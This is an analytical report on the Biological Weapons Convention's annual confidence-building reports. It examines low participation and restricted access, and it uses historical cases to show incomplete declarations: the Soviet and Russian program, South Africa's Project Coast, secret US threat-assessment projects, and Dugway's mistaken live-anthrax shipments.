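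In late 2024 the ISU held a workshop in Geneva for contact points from about 90 parties, and roughly 60 of them answered a poll. A third said they spent more than two weeks on their country's report. Forty-two percent had been involved in the work for only one or two years, and almost half said they needed at least some guidance. When staff change that often, a ministry may lose track of whom to ask, and the next official may have to start almost from scratch.

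### Restricted reports

States let only other treaty members read 65 percent of the reports filed by mid-August 2025. Feakes put the usual split at about 60 percent restricted and 40 percent public. Shearer and colleagues found a smaller public share in 2023, at 31 of 104 reports, or 30 percent. In August 2025, a journalist or academic could read about 36 reports, from roughly a fifth of the treaty's members.

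A government may have good reasons to restrict a report, since a list of laboratories with dangerous pathogens could attract thieves. But several interviewees pointed out that states routinely disclose similar or more sensitive information in other international reports. They suggested that some governments may not know their reports are restricted, or may have chosen that option years ago and never reconsidered it. Belgium and the United States file both a public and a restricted version, which is a workable alternative. Multiple delegations proposed a simpler approach that would let a state restrict parts of its report and publish the rest.

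Restricting a report can also make it harder for other governments to use. States may file in any of the six official UN languages, and the ISU does not translate the reports. One interviewee recalled an estimate that human translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's annual budget. The rebuilt website offers machine translation, but when the ISU announced this feature in 2023, it was meant to work only on public reports because it relied on outside software. Under that arrangement, a diplomat who could not read Russian would need a translator for a restricted report in Russian. Most states file in English, which limits the problem.

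### Who reads the reports

At the Geneva workshop, the ISU also asked the contact points whether they looked at other states' reports.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Regularly | 7% |
| Sometimes | 34% |
| Hardly ever | 30% |
| Never | 29% |

With about 60 respondents, 7 percent is roughly four people. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. Officials who attend a workshop and answer a poll probably care more about the treaty than those who do neither, so readership among all contact points may be even lower. But the poll may also understate readership across governments, because a workshop for contact points would have missed most of the officials in intelligence agencies and defense ministries, who have the most reason to study a rival's report.

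The website also appears to have a limited readership. By August 2025 it had more than 440 registered users from 126 parties, so a third of the parties had no registered user who could open restricted reports there. The site had received over 34,000 page views since March 2024, a modest number for a collection of more than 2,300 reports, especially as some of the views must have come from officials filing their own.

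The interviews suggest that governments that read the reports may choose only those from neighbors, countries with similar research, or states they suspect of prohibited work, and may read only one form. Interviewees said that even well-resourced governments may not be able to study the reports closely enough to make full use of them. The ISU has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyze the reports' content and publishes only participation statistics, so no official body tells the parties how many states declare biodefense programs or which declared laboratories have grown.

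Specialists have long complained about low participation, reports that may be incomplete, little analysis and restricted access. Shearer and colleagues cite Marie Chevrier, an American scholar of public policy, who wrote about the limits of the CBMs in 1998, and a 2011 article by Iris Hunger and S. Dingli. Researchers outside government have done some of the missing analysis, but they can work only with the public reports.

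A government that finds something odd in a report has no routine way to ask about it. A few delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they had raised questions privately with other states. States can request formal consultation under Article V, but doing so can look like an accusation. Interviewees preferred a friendlier procedure in which states could ask for context without seeming to audit each other.

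The contact points seem to want something similar, as 77 percent of those polled saw value in discussing the reports together. A yearly discussion would give officials a reason to read the reports beforehand, and it would let many governments hear answers that now go only to the government that asked. But some states might see it as a form of inspection and stop filing. Any formal change would need consensus, and in August 2026 negotiators were still arguing over how to handle proposals for updating the CBMs, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

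### How low value discourages filing

Shearer and colleagues think that low value and low participation reinforce each other. Officials see little point in the exchange when many states file nothing, some reports are doubtful and hardly anyone analyzes the rest, so they find it hard to justify spending two weeks on their own report. If they don't file, the exchange becomes less useful to other governments, which then have less reason to take part. The process could also work in reverse if governments used the reports more, because filing would seem more worthwhile and additional reports would make the collection more useful.

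This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the years since 2017 very well. Participation rose while the forms stayed the same, most reports remained restricted and the ISU still had no mandate to analyze them. The clearest change was that training and a better website reduced the effort required to file. Governments seem willing to file reports that few people will study, provided the work is manageable, but having more unread reports reduces suspicion only slightly.

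The same evidence suggests caution about adding questions to the forms, including questions on accidents and inspections, which the forms now lack. Interviewees consistently warned that extra work could drive states away. A state without a regulator like Canada's would have to build a system to collect inspection totals. A few extra questions, optional at first, would be less likely to undo the recent gains.

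### What a government learns from its own report

Compiling a report can be useful even if no foreign official reads it. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that the work helped them understand their own laboratories, research and biosecurity rules. They learned whom to contact at each institute, noticed new laws and saw gaps in existing ones. According to CBW Events, gathering the information also lets a government check that it knows about all the relevant activities under its jurisdiction, and it brings together ministries that rarely discuss the treaty with each other.

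Poorer countries have another incentive. Interviewees from low- and lower-middle-income states valued the reports as a way to find partners and assistance, and donors can use them to see which countries need help with laboratories or legislation.

These accounts come mainly from governments that already file, and none of them measures the benefit. A government could survey its own laboratories without sending the results to Geneva, but many would probably put the survey off without the annual deadline, which gives a junior official a reason to call the agriculture ministry. The survey works only if respondents answer honestly. When an army hides a weapons program from its own foreign ministry, the official compiling the report can ask every department and still file a false report in good faith.

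## The Soviet Union and South Africa: past weapons programs declared incompletely

The Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret biological weapons programs, and outsiders later learned enough about each to compare it with what the government had declared. The Soviet Union took part in the annual CBM exchange while its program was still running. South Africa's democratic government inherited a program that had already ended and allowed public hearings about it, but still left the program's offensive work out of its CBM reports.

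### Sverdlovsk and the infected meat

In the spring of 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed infected meat sold without the usual inspection. The United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, in its closing remarks to the first Review Conference. The two governments also discussed it privately, in talks that UNIDIR describes as a "dialogue of the deaf".

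The best evidence against the Soviet account came from a study that Meselson and colleagues published in *Science* in 1994. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip between a military microbiology facility and the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would have caused cases wherever people ate it. They concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility.

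The annual reports never covered the Sverdlovsk outbreak, because the exchange began eight years later. An outbreak form would probably have made little difference. The Soviet government told foreign diplomats that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak and would have written the same on the form. Other states would still have lacked information about where the victims had been.

### What Moscow reported while the program ran

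Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the Soviet program. Their book documents a 65-year effort involving 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of the program in 1972, the year it signed the treaty banning such weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' article *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

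A false belief may have driven part of this expansion. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that American intelligence spread stories that the United States was still making biological weapons after it officially stopped in 1969. Soviet officials appear to have believed this and increased production of an anthrax weapon in response, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The parties later created the CBMs to reduce such suspicions, but Soviet officials who thought Washington was lying about its whole program would have had little reason to trust its annual CBM report.

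Much of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government set up in 1973 and passed off as part of the civilian health and medical industry. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in the later inspections, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that its real purpose was to research, develop and produce weapons. But he places Biopreparat at the edge of the program, where it supplied expertise and respectability to a military core that outsiders never saw.

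Moscow says it has filed a report every year since 1987. The first was due by 15 October 1987, according to a United Nations background paper, so the Soviet Union had five rounds of reporting before it dissolved in December 1991. The forms did not yet cover biodefense or past weapons programs in those years.

The question about laboratories could have brought some of Biopreparat's institutes into the reports, since they handled very dangerous pathogens. But the Soviet Union could have listed the institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, as a civilian center for microbiology that studied plague, without saying anything false. A foreign reader would have learned that the institute existed, which is useful, but not that its staff were developing weapons.

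According to the U.S. State Department (2025), Russia has never disclosed any of its defense ministry's sites, or any testing at them, in its CBM reports. This accusation comes from a rival government and concerns Russia's reports, so it does not settle which sites the Soviet Union named before 1992. But it is easier to check than most accusations about biological weapons, because every party to the treaty can read the reports.

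Whatever the Soviet reports listed, Moscow filed them while it was violating Article I on an enormous scale.

### The defector and the first visits

The secrecy began to break down in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British agencies already had a good deal of intelligence about the program, but Kelly thinks it took Pasechnik's account of its nature and scale to get their leaders' attention. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited experts from both countries to visit Biopreparat sites.

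The three governments first had to negotiate how long the visits would last, what the visitors could see and which vaccinations they needed. These talks gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the joint team arrived at Obolensk in January 1991, officials kept it out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff said they were studying smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

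A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, later confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had taken part in the visits as a Soviet official. He knew more about the organization as a whole than Pasechnik did. Without these two men, the inspectors would have had much less information to judge their hosts' claims.

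### Russia's admission in Form F

In April 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program, and he banned further work. The newspaper *Izvestiya* responded with the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", as given in English in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

The parties had just created a form for such admissions. Form F, added in 1991, covers past offensive and defensive research and development since the start of 1946. In the version UNODA now publishes, a state says whether it had each kind of program, gives the dates and summarizes the work. The summary should indicate whether the program included production, testing, weaponization, stockpiling or the destruction of weapons.

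Russia's 1992 CBM report explicitly acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty between 1975 and 1991, according to UNIDIR. The admission is surprising, since specialists strongly doubt that states will incriminate themselves in these reports. But by then the United States and Britain had been pressing Moscow about the program for about two years, and they had Pasechnik's testimony and the findings of their own visits.

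The admission was also incomplete. In a September 1992 joint statement with the United States and Britain, Russia had to promise to clarify its report on past activities. More than thirty years later, the U.S. State Department still describes Russia's acknowledgment as partial and its later reports as "incomplete and misleading". The department also says Russia has provided no evidence that it ended key activities and has criminalized disclosing information about the Soviet program.

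Kelly thinks part of the problem is the form, which he calls "too minimalist" to show how large a program was or what it achieved. A government can state that it once produced biological weapons without saying how much it made, at which factories, or what happened to the equipment and staff. Other states would need those details to judge whether the program had ended. Kelly suggests that governments could disclose the sensitive parts confidentially, so that a full account would not help anyone else build weapons.

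### How the trilateral visits stalled

The joint statement of September 1992, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, was an attempt to get such an account and check it. Russia said it had stopped offensive research, dismantled production lines, closed its test facilities and dissolved the defense ministry department in charge. It agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visits to military sites were to follow on a reciprocal basis, under principles the three governments still had to negotiate.

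The table lists the visits that Kelly describes, including those before the agreement.

| Date | Visitors | Places visited |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Biopreparat institutes in Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Utah; Fort Detrick, Maryland; Jefferson, Arkansas; Swiftwater, Pennsylvania |
| October 1993 | American and British | A veterinary virology institute in Pokrov and a chemical plant in Berdsk |
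| January 1994 | American and British | A chemical plant in Omutninsk and, for a second time, the Obolensk institute |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two sites of the drug company Pfizer and the Plum Island animal disease center in New York |
| March 1994 | Russian | The drug company Evans Medical in Liverpool |

Each side made eight visits. The Soviet team saw three American military sites that had contributed to the offensive program the United States ended in 1969. The American and British teams never got into a Soviet or Russian military site.

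The visitors found evidence that contradicted Moscow's earlier denials. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, they saw signs of activity after 1975, including large-scale production facilities in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. They did not find conclusive proof, and they could not always see a whole site. The Berdsk and Omutninsk facilities shared their locations with other organizations of concern. Russia insisted on a legal definition of each facility, so seeing the neighboring buildings would have counted as another of the four visits allowed in that round.

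An inquiry that Yeltsin ordered into Pasechnik's old institute was even less useful. A commission of senior Russian academics met there in November 1992, with American and British observers. The observers ended up asking the questions while the commission watched, and the commission then concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper.

Reciprocity helped make the visits acceptable in Moscow, but it also let Russia turn attention from its own program to Western laboratories. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before the company would admit the Russians. Kelly believes that the industry's anger helped lead the United States to reject a verification protocol in 2001.

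By 1994 the talks had turned to rules for future visits, including access to military sites. Russia wanted to limit each visit to two days and to define sites narrowly. At a meeting in London that April, the United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their past programs, but Russia gave nothing in return. Its presentation in Moscow that October fell well short of what the others expected. The process ended with an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister to the US secretary of state, which went unanswered.

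Russia's refusal to open its military sites was a major reason for the failure, but the United States and Britain also stopped pursuing the matter, as they had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The visits still achieved a good deal. They confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places the teams saw, and some equipment at Obolensk was destroyed, although Kelly isn't sure how far the visits caused the changes at Biopreparat sites. Many institutes were short of money in the 1990s, which gave them a reason to take up civilian work.

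### The dispute with Russia today

In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department concluded that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons program. It believes Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It points to the expensive renovation of a defense ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad, north-east of Moscow, where Soviet scientists worked on turning viruses into weapons. The renovation continued in 2024.

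The department also says Russia has consistently ticked "nothing new to declare" for its biodefense program. That answer is hard to reconcile with a large renovation at the institute in Sergiyev Posad if the institute works on biodefense, as one would expect of an army virology center. But new buildings don't show what work is done inside, and the public version of the American report contains little evidence about that.

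Public evidence therefore supports the complaint about Russia's reporting better than the claim that Russia has an active weapons program. Writing for UNIDIR in 2019, Lentzos noted that no independently verified public reporting showed any state maintaining such a program. Kelly, who was no defender of Moscow, warned that political interpretation had influenced Western assessments of the Russian sites. He found that by 2002 experts disagreed widely about whether the program was active, dormant or beyond revival. However, Russia could have reduced that uncertainty by opening its military sites, and its refusal is a good reason to remain suspicious.

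Russia denies the accusation and says it has no stockpile and does no illegal development or production, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. After an earlier American report made a similar charge, the foreign ministry replied within a day that Russia was committed to strictly following the treaty, RFE/RL reported. Russia also makes accusations of its own, most recently about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The two governments did not discuss Russia's compliance in 2024.

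They still exchange questions about outbreaks. In October 2026 an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and officials gave conflicting accounts of the death, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The State Department officially asked Moscow for information about the plague scare, according to Knox (2026), *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*. Conflicting accounts are not evidence of weapons work. But Russia's CBM report covering 2026 is not due until April 2027, so a government that wants a prompt answer has to ask directly.

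### South Africa's missing offensive program

South Africa's military ran a secret chemical and biological warfare program called Project Coast between 1981 and 1995. Its main intended targets were the African National Congress (the liberation movement that came to power in 1994) and its supporters. Some of the biological work was meant to produce assassination weapons.

Much of this became public. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, held a public hearing on the program in the late 1990s. Prosecutors later criminally charged the program's former head, the army doctor Wouter Basson, and a court acquitted him in 2002. The country's health professions council also held a disciplinary hearing. The South African researcher Chandré Gould and a co-author used the public documents to write a 300-page study, which UNIDIR published with a South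 African research center. The study showed that the biological part of Project Coast included offensive and defensive research and development.

Gould and the social scientist Brian Rappert reported in *Confidence, the prohibition and learning from the past* (2014) that South Africa had never declared an offensive biological program in its CBMs. Nineteen years after Project Coast ended, the country's Form F still omitted the offensive work described in published documents.

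Specialists knew about the omission. In a 2006 study for a Hamburg arms control center, Nicolas Isla compared what several countries had declared about their past programs on eight subjects, from research and testing to military doctrine and the conversion of facilities to peaceful use. He recommended encouraging new submissions from states such as South Africa. Eight years later, Rappert and Gould found no revised declaration.

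This is partly because officials disagreed about what counts as "offensive". One told Rappert and Gould that the program "wasn't actually an offensive programme" because it had only sought assassination weapons. Another doubted that the state had directed the work and suggested that individuals might have acted on their own. A third recalled a debate within his government about whether it mattered who the targets were, since many officials thought an offensive program was one aimed at other countries.

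These arguments are weak. Article I covers hostile purposes as well as armed conflict, and killing political opponents is plainly one. The article has no exception for a government that attacks its own citizens. It is more reasonable to question whether officials had authorized every project, but a state could explain any doubts in the written summary that Form F calls for. South Africa could have described the work there and said that it disputed the label.

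### Why other governments did not ask

Rappert and Gould wanted to know how a well-documented program had become a non-issue in Geneva. They reviewed documents from BWC meetings between 2007 and 2012 and found little or no attention to South Africa's declaration, or to any other country's entry on a past offensive program. From August 2013, they also interviewed South Africans and prominent participants in recent discussions of the CBMs.

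Their interviewees guessed that between 1 percent and just under 10 percent of BWC delegates knew about the program. These guesses are plausible, since officials change jobs often and many have little time for the treaty. But ignorance can't explain why the delegates who did know stayed silent.

Those delegates had reasons to keep quiet. An official who raised the matter might seem to be playing politics, or look badly informed if a detail turned out to be wrong. South Africa had also been a constructive participant in BWC meetings since the early 1990s, and diplomats saw little to gain from embarrassing it. Some thought the program was in the past, or was minor compared with the other crimes of apartheid. Because they avoided the subject, they seldom tested these views on one another.

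Rappert and Gould call this "defensive reasoning", a term from the American organizational scholar Chris Argyris. People avoid a subject that could embarrass someone, and then avoid mentioning that they are avoiding it. The researchers noticed that they did this too. In early interviews, they were reluctant to press interviewees about their part in the omission. They also shortened the phrase "cover up and bypass" to "bypass" in their analysis, after hearing that the full phrase would put governments off.

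The researchers' explanation fits the evidence, but it rests on a small number of selected interviewees, many of whom gave opinions without reasons. The researchers refined it by showing it to later interviewees, who largely agreed. Their agreement offers some support, but people may readily accept an explanation that blames the system rather than individuals. A simpler explanation for much of the silence is that no one was responsible for asking. A question about Form F has to come from a particular government, which then faces all the diplomatic consequences of asking.

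Rappert and Gould themselves saw a case against publicly shaming South Africa. Pressure might produce a corrected form, but it might also lead other states to disclose less. That risk is real when a government has something current to hide. South Africa was about as easy a case as could arise, because the government responsible was gone and the facts were already public. If other states could not politely question South Africa, they are unlikely to question a government that would resist.

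The silence also suggests that confidence in a country depends on much more than its report. Russia admitted past violations in Form F and is still widely distrusted, while South Africa left out its offensive program and kept its good reputation. South Africa's change of government and public hearings probably reassured other states far more than an amended form could have. Rappert and Gould write that something other than the declaration seems to have established confidence in the country. One of their interviewees asked why anyone should focus on the CBMs at all when the real need was a verification protocol.

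### Whether a partial admission helps

An incomplete declaration may still be better than none, because other governments can check it. In its 1992 report, Russia admitted violating the treaty. The United States and Britain could then ask Russia to clarify its own report, which is easier than asking it to respond to secret intelligence. A written admission also makes it harder for later governments to return to a complete denial.

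The Russian case only partly supports this view. The visits to Biopreparat began more than a year before Russia filed Form F, and the inspectors relied on defectors and satellite images to decide where to go and what to believe. Most parties to the treaty have neither, so they could read Russia's admission but had little means of discovering what it left out.

A partial admission can also protect a government from further questions. Once a state has completed Form F, it can tick "nothing new to declare" each year, even if the old entry is incomplete. Russia's admission was useful while two powerful governments were willing to follow it up, but much less useful after they stopped in 1996. South Africa's declaration never received that kind of follow-up.

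A later draft text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which worked on a verification protocol from 1995, would have legally required each party to declare its past offensive and defensive programs. But the draft contained an optional phrase exempting states that had already provided this information in their CBM reports. If states had adopted the draft with that phrase, Russia and South Africa could each have argued that the form they had already filed was enough.

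## The United States: defensive projects left out of the reports, and safety failures at a declared site

The Soviet Union and South Africa left offensive weapons work out of their reports. The United States left out secret projects it regarded as defensive. This case is harder to judge because the treaty permits defensive work. Later, an Army laboratory that the United States had declared was found to have shipped live anthrax by mistake for more than ten years.

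### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been secretly copying the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) relied largely on unnamed officials, but the White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). Specialists use the term "threat assessment" for such work, in which a government studies or reproduces an offensive capability to learn how to defend against it.

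In the 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment*, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker gives the code names of all three projects and identifies the agencies behind them.

| Project | Agency | Work | Status in September 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Partial replica of a small Soviet germ bomb | Finished |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department | Small germ factory in the Nevada desert, built from commercially available equipment | Finished |
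| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency, also part of the Defense Department | Plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain first made in Russia and test the American vaccine against it | Awaiting approval |

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bombs, and its spies had failed to find or buy one. The agency therefore had a replica built, and the military contractor Battelle tested how well it spread its contents. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb needs. Both the replica and the Nevada factory used harmless stand-ins for germs. Defense officials said the factory showed how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could build one.

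Jefferson grew out of Russian scientists' work on an anthrax strain, which they described at a conference in 1995 and published in 1997. The publication alarmed the Pentagon, which had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers against anthrax. American officials asked for a sample of the strain, and Russia repeatedly promised one but never sent it. In September 2001 the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that no scientific work on recreating the strain had started, according to *DIA Hopes to Grow Anthrax Variant to Test Vaccine*, a report from the military news service DVIDS.

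### Whether the projects were lawful

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), Clarke told reporters that "all of the work is consistent with U.S. treaty obligations". The government based its case on the purpose of the work. CIA lawyers approved the replica because they considered its purpose defensive. White House aides became worried when they learned of the project, and a White House lawyer led a review by several departments, which reached the same conclusion.

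That agreement broke down after the tests ended in 2000. A State Department official argued that the treaty's ban on developing or acquiring weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Another official said that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". The CIA still insisted that it had the legal authority for such tests but ended the project.

The dispute is about how to interpret Article I. Its ban on agents and toxins depends on what they are for, but Tucker reports that several legal scholars read its separate ban on weapons and equipment designed for hostile use as unconditional. On their reading, the drafters wanted to stop a government from collecting every component of a weapon under cover of defensive research, a practice that would make it impossible for others to judge compliance.

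The critics have the better reading of the text. A government lawyer could reply that a replica built for measurements is not designed for hostile use, but Soviet engineers designed the original for that use, and copying a weapon does not change what it was designed to do. The missing fuse makes the case less clear, since a device that cannot work may not count as a weapon.

The other two projects are easier to defend. Bacchus produced no dangerous germs. Jefferson would have required scientists to recreate a dangerous modified strain, so the amount they made and what they did with it afterward would have mattered. A small sample kept only to test a vaccine would have had an obvious protective purpose.

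American policy had once been stricter than the government's position in 2001. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, a memorandum from his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, allowed research into "offensive aspects" where necessary to develop defenses. In December 1975, nine months after the treaty entered into force, a later adviser, Brent Scowcroft, issued narrower guidelines. They permitted "vulnerability studies" and work on equipment such as masks, air filters and detectors, but did not authorize creating new pathogens or weapon techniques for threat assessment. Tucker thinks the secret projects clearly exceeded these limits. That seems right for the bomb, but Bacchus is more debatable, since a study of how easily an enemy could build a germ factory is arguably a vulnerability study.

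James Leonard, who headed the delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought research on microbes or even munitions could be justified, depending on the details. He called the secret projects, as the reporters described them to him, "foolish, but not illegal".

### Why the projects were missing from the reports

According to Tucker, the United States mentioned none of the three projects in its CBM reports. He writes that the Bush administration, in justifying this, seemed to imply that the reports covered only the Defense Department, not the CIA or other agencies. That reading resembles the 1991 understanding that Part 2 of Form A was about military programs. It might excuse omitting Clear Vision but not Bacchus, which a Defense Department agency ran. Jefferson also belonged to the department, although there was little to report if work on the strain had not begun.

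The wording of Form A provides a better excuse, because a state has to summarize its main research and give its total funding but does not have to list every project. American officials could have included the cost of a small secret project in the total, left out its description and still argued that the form was complete. This argument was politically weak, because Washington had long presented its reports as the standard for other countries to follow. Tucker thinks the omissions damaged Washington's credibility.

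The officials who compiled the reports may not have known about all the work. Former senior officials told Miller and colleagues that even the Clinton White House was unaware of the full scope of the research. The Pentagon had not told the White House about the Nevada factory, and nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects. The CIA's spokesman said the agency had briefed the National Security Council staff and the appropriate congressional committees on its own work. Both accounts may be true, since the CIA had no duty to report on the Pentagon's factory.

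Each agency was also responsible for checking its own compliance with the treaty. The Defense Department's review group for biodefense programs did not answer to the State Department, which leads on interpreting arms control treaties. Tucker warned that lawyers employed by an agency with a stake in a project may come under pressure to find loopholes. He proposed that a board with members from several departments review all threat assessment, including projects the government does not acknowledge. The board would also have helped with the CBMs, because it would at least have had a complete list of projects.

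### How secret defensive work looks from abroad

A foreign government that learned of the three projects would have seen a germ bomb, a germ factory and a plan for a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Together these look like the main parts of a weapons program. The evidence that pointed to a defensive purpose, such as the missing fuse, the harmless test materials and the lawyers' advice, was also secret.

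Some American officials told Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same things. Tucker gives the example of Iran, which he thinks the United States would almost certainly have accused of violating the treaty.

He calls the wider problem a "biological security dilemma". Governments cannot see one another's intentions, so they react to capabilities. When one country studies a possible weapon to defend against it, a rival sees a new capability and starts similar research. Both programs may begin as defensive, but a program can gain momentum and eventually become offensive.

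Jefferson's history resembles the first steps of this process. Russian scientists described their work as peaceful, the Pentagon saw a possible weapon in it, and American officials planned to recreate the strain. The day after the *Times* story, an Associated Press headline read "US anthrax plan worries Russians" (listed in Acronym Institute 2001).

Openness about an experiment reassures others only if they can check the part that worries them. In this case, the Russians had presented and published their results, and the publication alarmed the Pentagon. A sample of the strain might have eased that alarm, because American scientists could then have tested their vaccine without making the strain themselves.

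Brugger noted in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that other governments said little in public about the American projects, even though the story appeared only weeks after Washington had rejected a verification protocol for the treaty. The September 11 attacks came a week after the story and probably left diplomats little time for it. Governments may also have drawn conclusions that they saw no advantage in announcing, as some did about South Africa.

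*United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* goes further than Tucker, concluding that threat assessment makes biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease. This claim is hard to test. The muted reaction in 2001 does not suggest that the revelations did much immediate damage to the norm, but they gave a useful precedent to any government that wanted to hide its own work.

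### Live anthrax from a declared laboratory

Dugway Proving Ground is an Army test site in Utah. Its Life Sciences Division grew anthrax bacteria, killed the spores with radiation and shipped them to laboratories that were developing defenses against biological weapons. It was the only Defense Department laboratory that produced such material on a large scale for outside customers.

On 22 May 2015, a private company told the CDC, the federal public health agency, that it had found live spores in one of these shipments. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), published that December, found that Dugway had prepared 86 batches of supposedly dead anthrax between 2004 and 2015, and had certified every one as dead after testing it. Using a new method from the CDC, the laboratory retested the 33 batches still in stock and found small numbers of live spores in 17 of them.

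Samples from those 17 batches had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states, the District of Columbia, three US territories and nine foreign countries. The Government Accountability Office's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counted 575 shipments. The real number may be higher, because nobody could retest the 53 batches that were no longer in stock. If live spores were as common in those batches as in the tested ones, about 27 of them would have contained some.

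The Army called the shipments a serious breach of regulations but found that they had posed no risk to public health. It could not establish a single cause. Scientists knew too little about how much radiation was needed to kill the spores in different samples, or whether damaged spores could repair themselves over time. Some spores might therefore have gone undetected in the original test and recovered later. The regulations also required that the material contain no live spores. A laboratory could guarantee this only by testing the whole batch, which would use it up.

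After staff cuts at the laboratory, the remaining employees took on extra duties, and managers put too little money and effort into quality control. Investigators described a "culture of complacency" that went back to at least 2008. Leaders failed to investigate accidents, and blamed outsiders or played down incidents when they reported to higher headquarters. Some employees had manipulated or carelessly prepared records used to certify that spores were dead. The Army named twelve people to consider holding accountable, but did not find that any individual had directly caused the shipments.

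An earlier Pentagon review, published in July 2015, found that the staff appeared to have followed their procedures correctly and that the procedures were at fault, according to Inside Defense. The review counted only 86 receiving laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Five months later, the count had more than doubled and the findings about the staff were much more critical. Even a government that investigates seriously and publishes the results may need several attempts to find out what happened in its own laboratory.

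### What the American reports said about Dugway

The United States had declared this laboratory, Dugway's Lothar Salomon Test Facility. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2014* (2014) summarizes the public American reports covering 2011 to 2013. The reports list the facility with 48 civilian employees, no military staff, and funding from the departments of defense, homeland security and justice. The funding fell from about $4.3 million in 2011 to $4.1 million in 2013.

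All of this could be accurate without revealing the shipments. The falling budget fits the Army's later finding about stretched resources, but no reader could have inferred faulty safety procedures from a 5 percent cut. The next public U.S. report, the State Department's *Confidence-Building Measure Return Covering 2014* (2015), is dated 15 April 2015, five weeks before the company found live spores. By then the shipments had been going on for more than a decade, and the officials responsible for the report had no reason to suspect a problem with them.

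The declared details could help explain the laboratory's growth, but they offered no help with the danger inside it. In August 2014, builders started on a $30 million, 41,200-square-foot annex next to the existing 32,000-square-foot laboratory, according to the U.S. Army's *Dugway Builds Annex to Test Defenses Against Biological Weapons*. A foreign analyst might have noticed on satellite images that a military germ laboratory was more than doubling in size. The location, funders and work listed in a CBM report would have helped to explain the new building.

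Form A has no questions about safety performance, but adding them might not have exposed the problem. Inspectors had visited Dugway every two or three years. They announced their visits, and laboratories prepared extensively and tended to cut back work with dangerous agents during them. The inspectors checked written procedures and the condition of the building but did not review how the laboratory produced its material. If the United States had reported the number of inspections, it would have looked reassuring. A yearly total of accidents would have depended on the same leaders who had played accidents down.

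A question about action by outside regulators would have been more useful. In August 2015, Army investigators found contamination outside the primary containment in one of the laboratories. The CDC inspected the site again and suspended the laboratory's registration, first for anthrax and then for all the dangerous agents it regulates. A state could report such suspensions without judging its own performance. But the answer would still have come too late to prevent the shipments, because the CDC acted only after a customer had found live spores.

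By 2018 the Defense Department had taken steps on the 35 recommendations in the Army's report, but GAO still called for better management of the program.

### Current American practice

There is no clear sign that the American practice of filing both a public and a restricted report changed in 2025 or 2026.

The public version is detailed by international standards. In its report on 2013, the United States declared 14 biodefense programs and 30 facilities, with staff numbers and funding for most of them. Fewer than half the programs belonged to the Defense Department. The others belonged to civilian departments, including health, agriculture and homeland security, so the United States no longer follows the reading it seemed to suggest in 2001, that the declarations cover only military programs.

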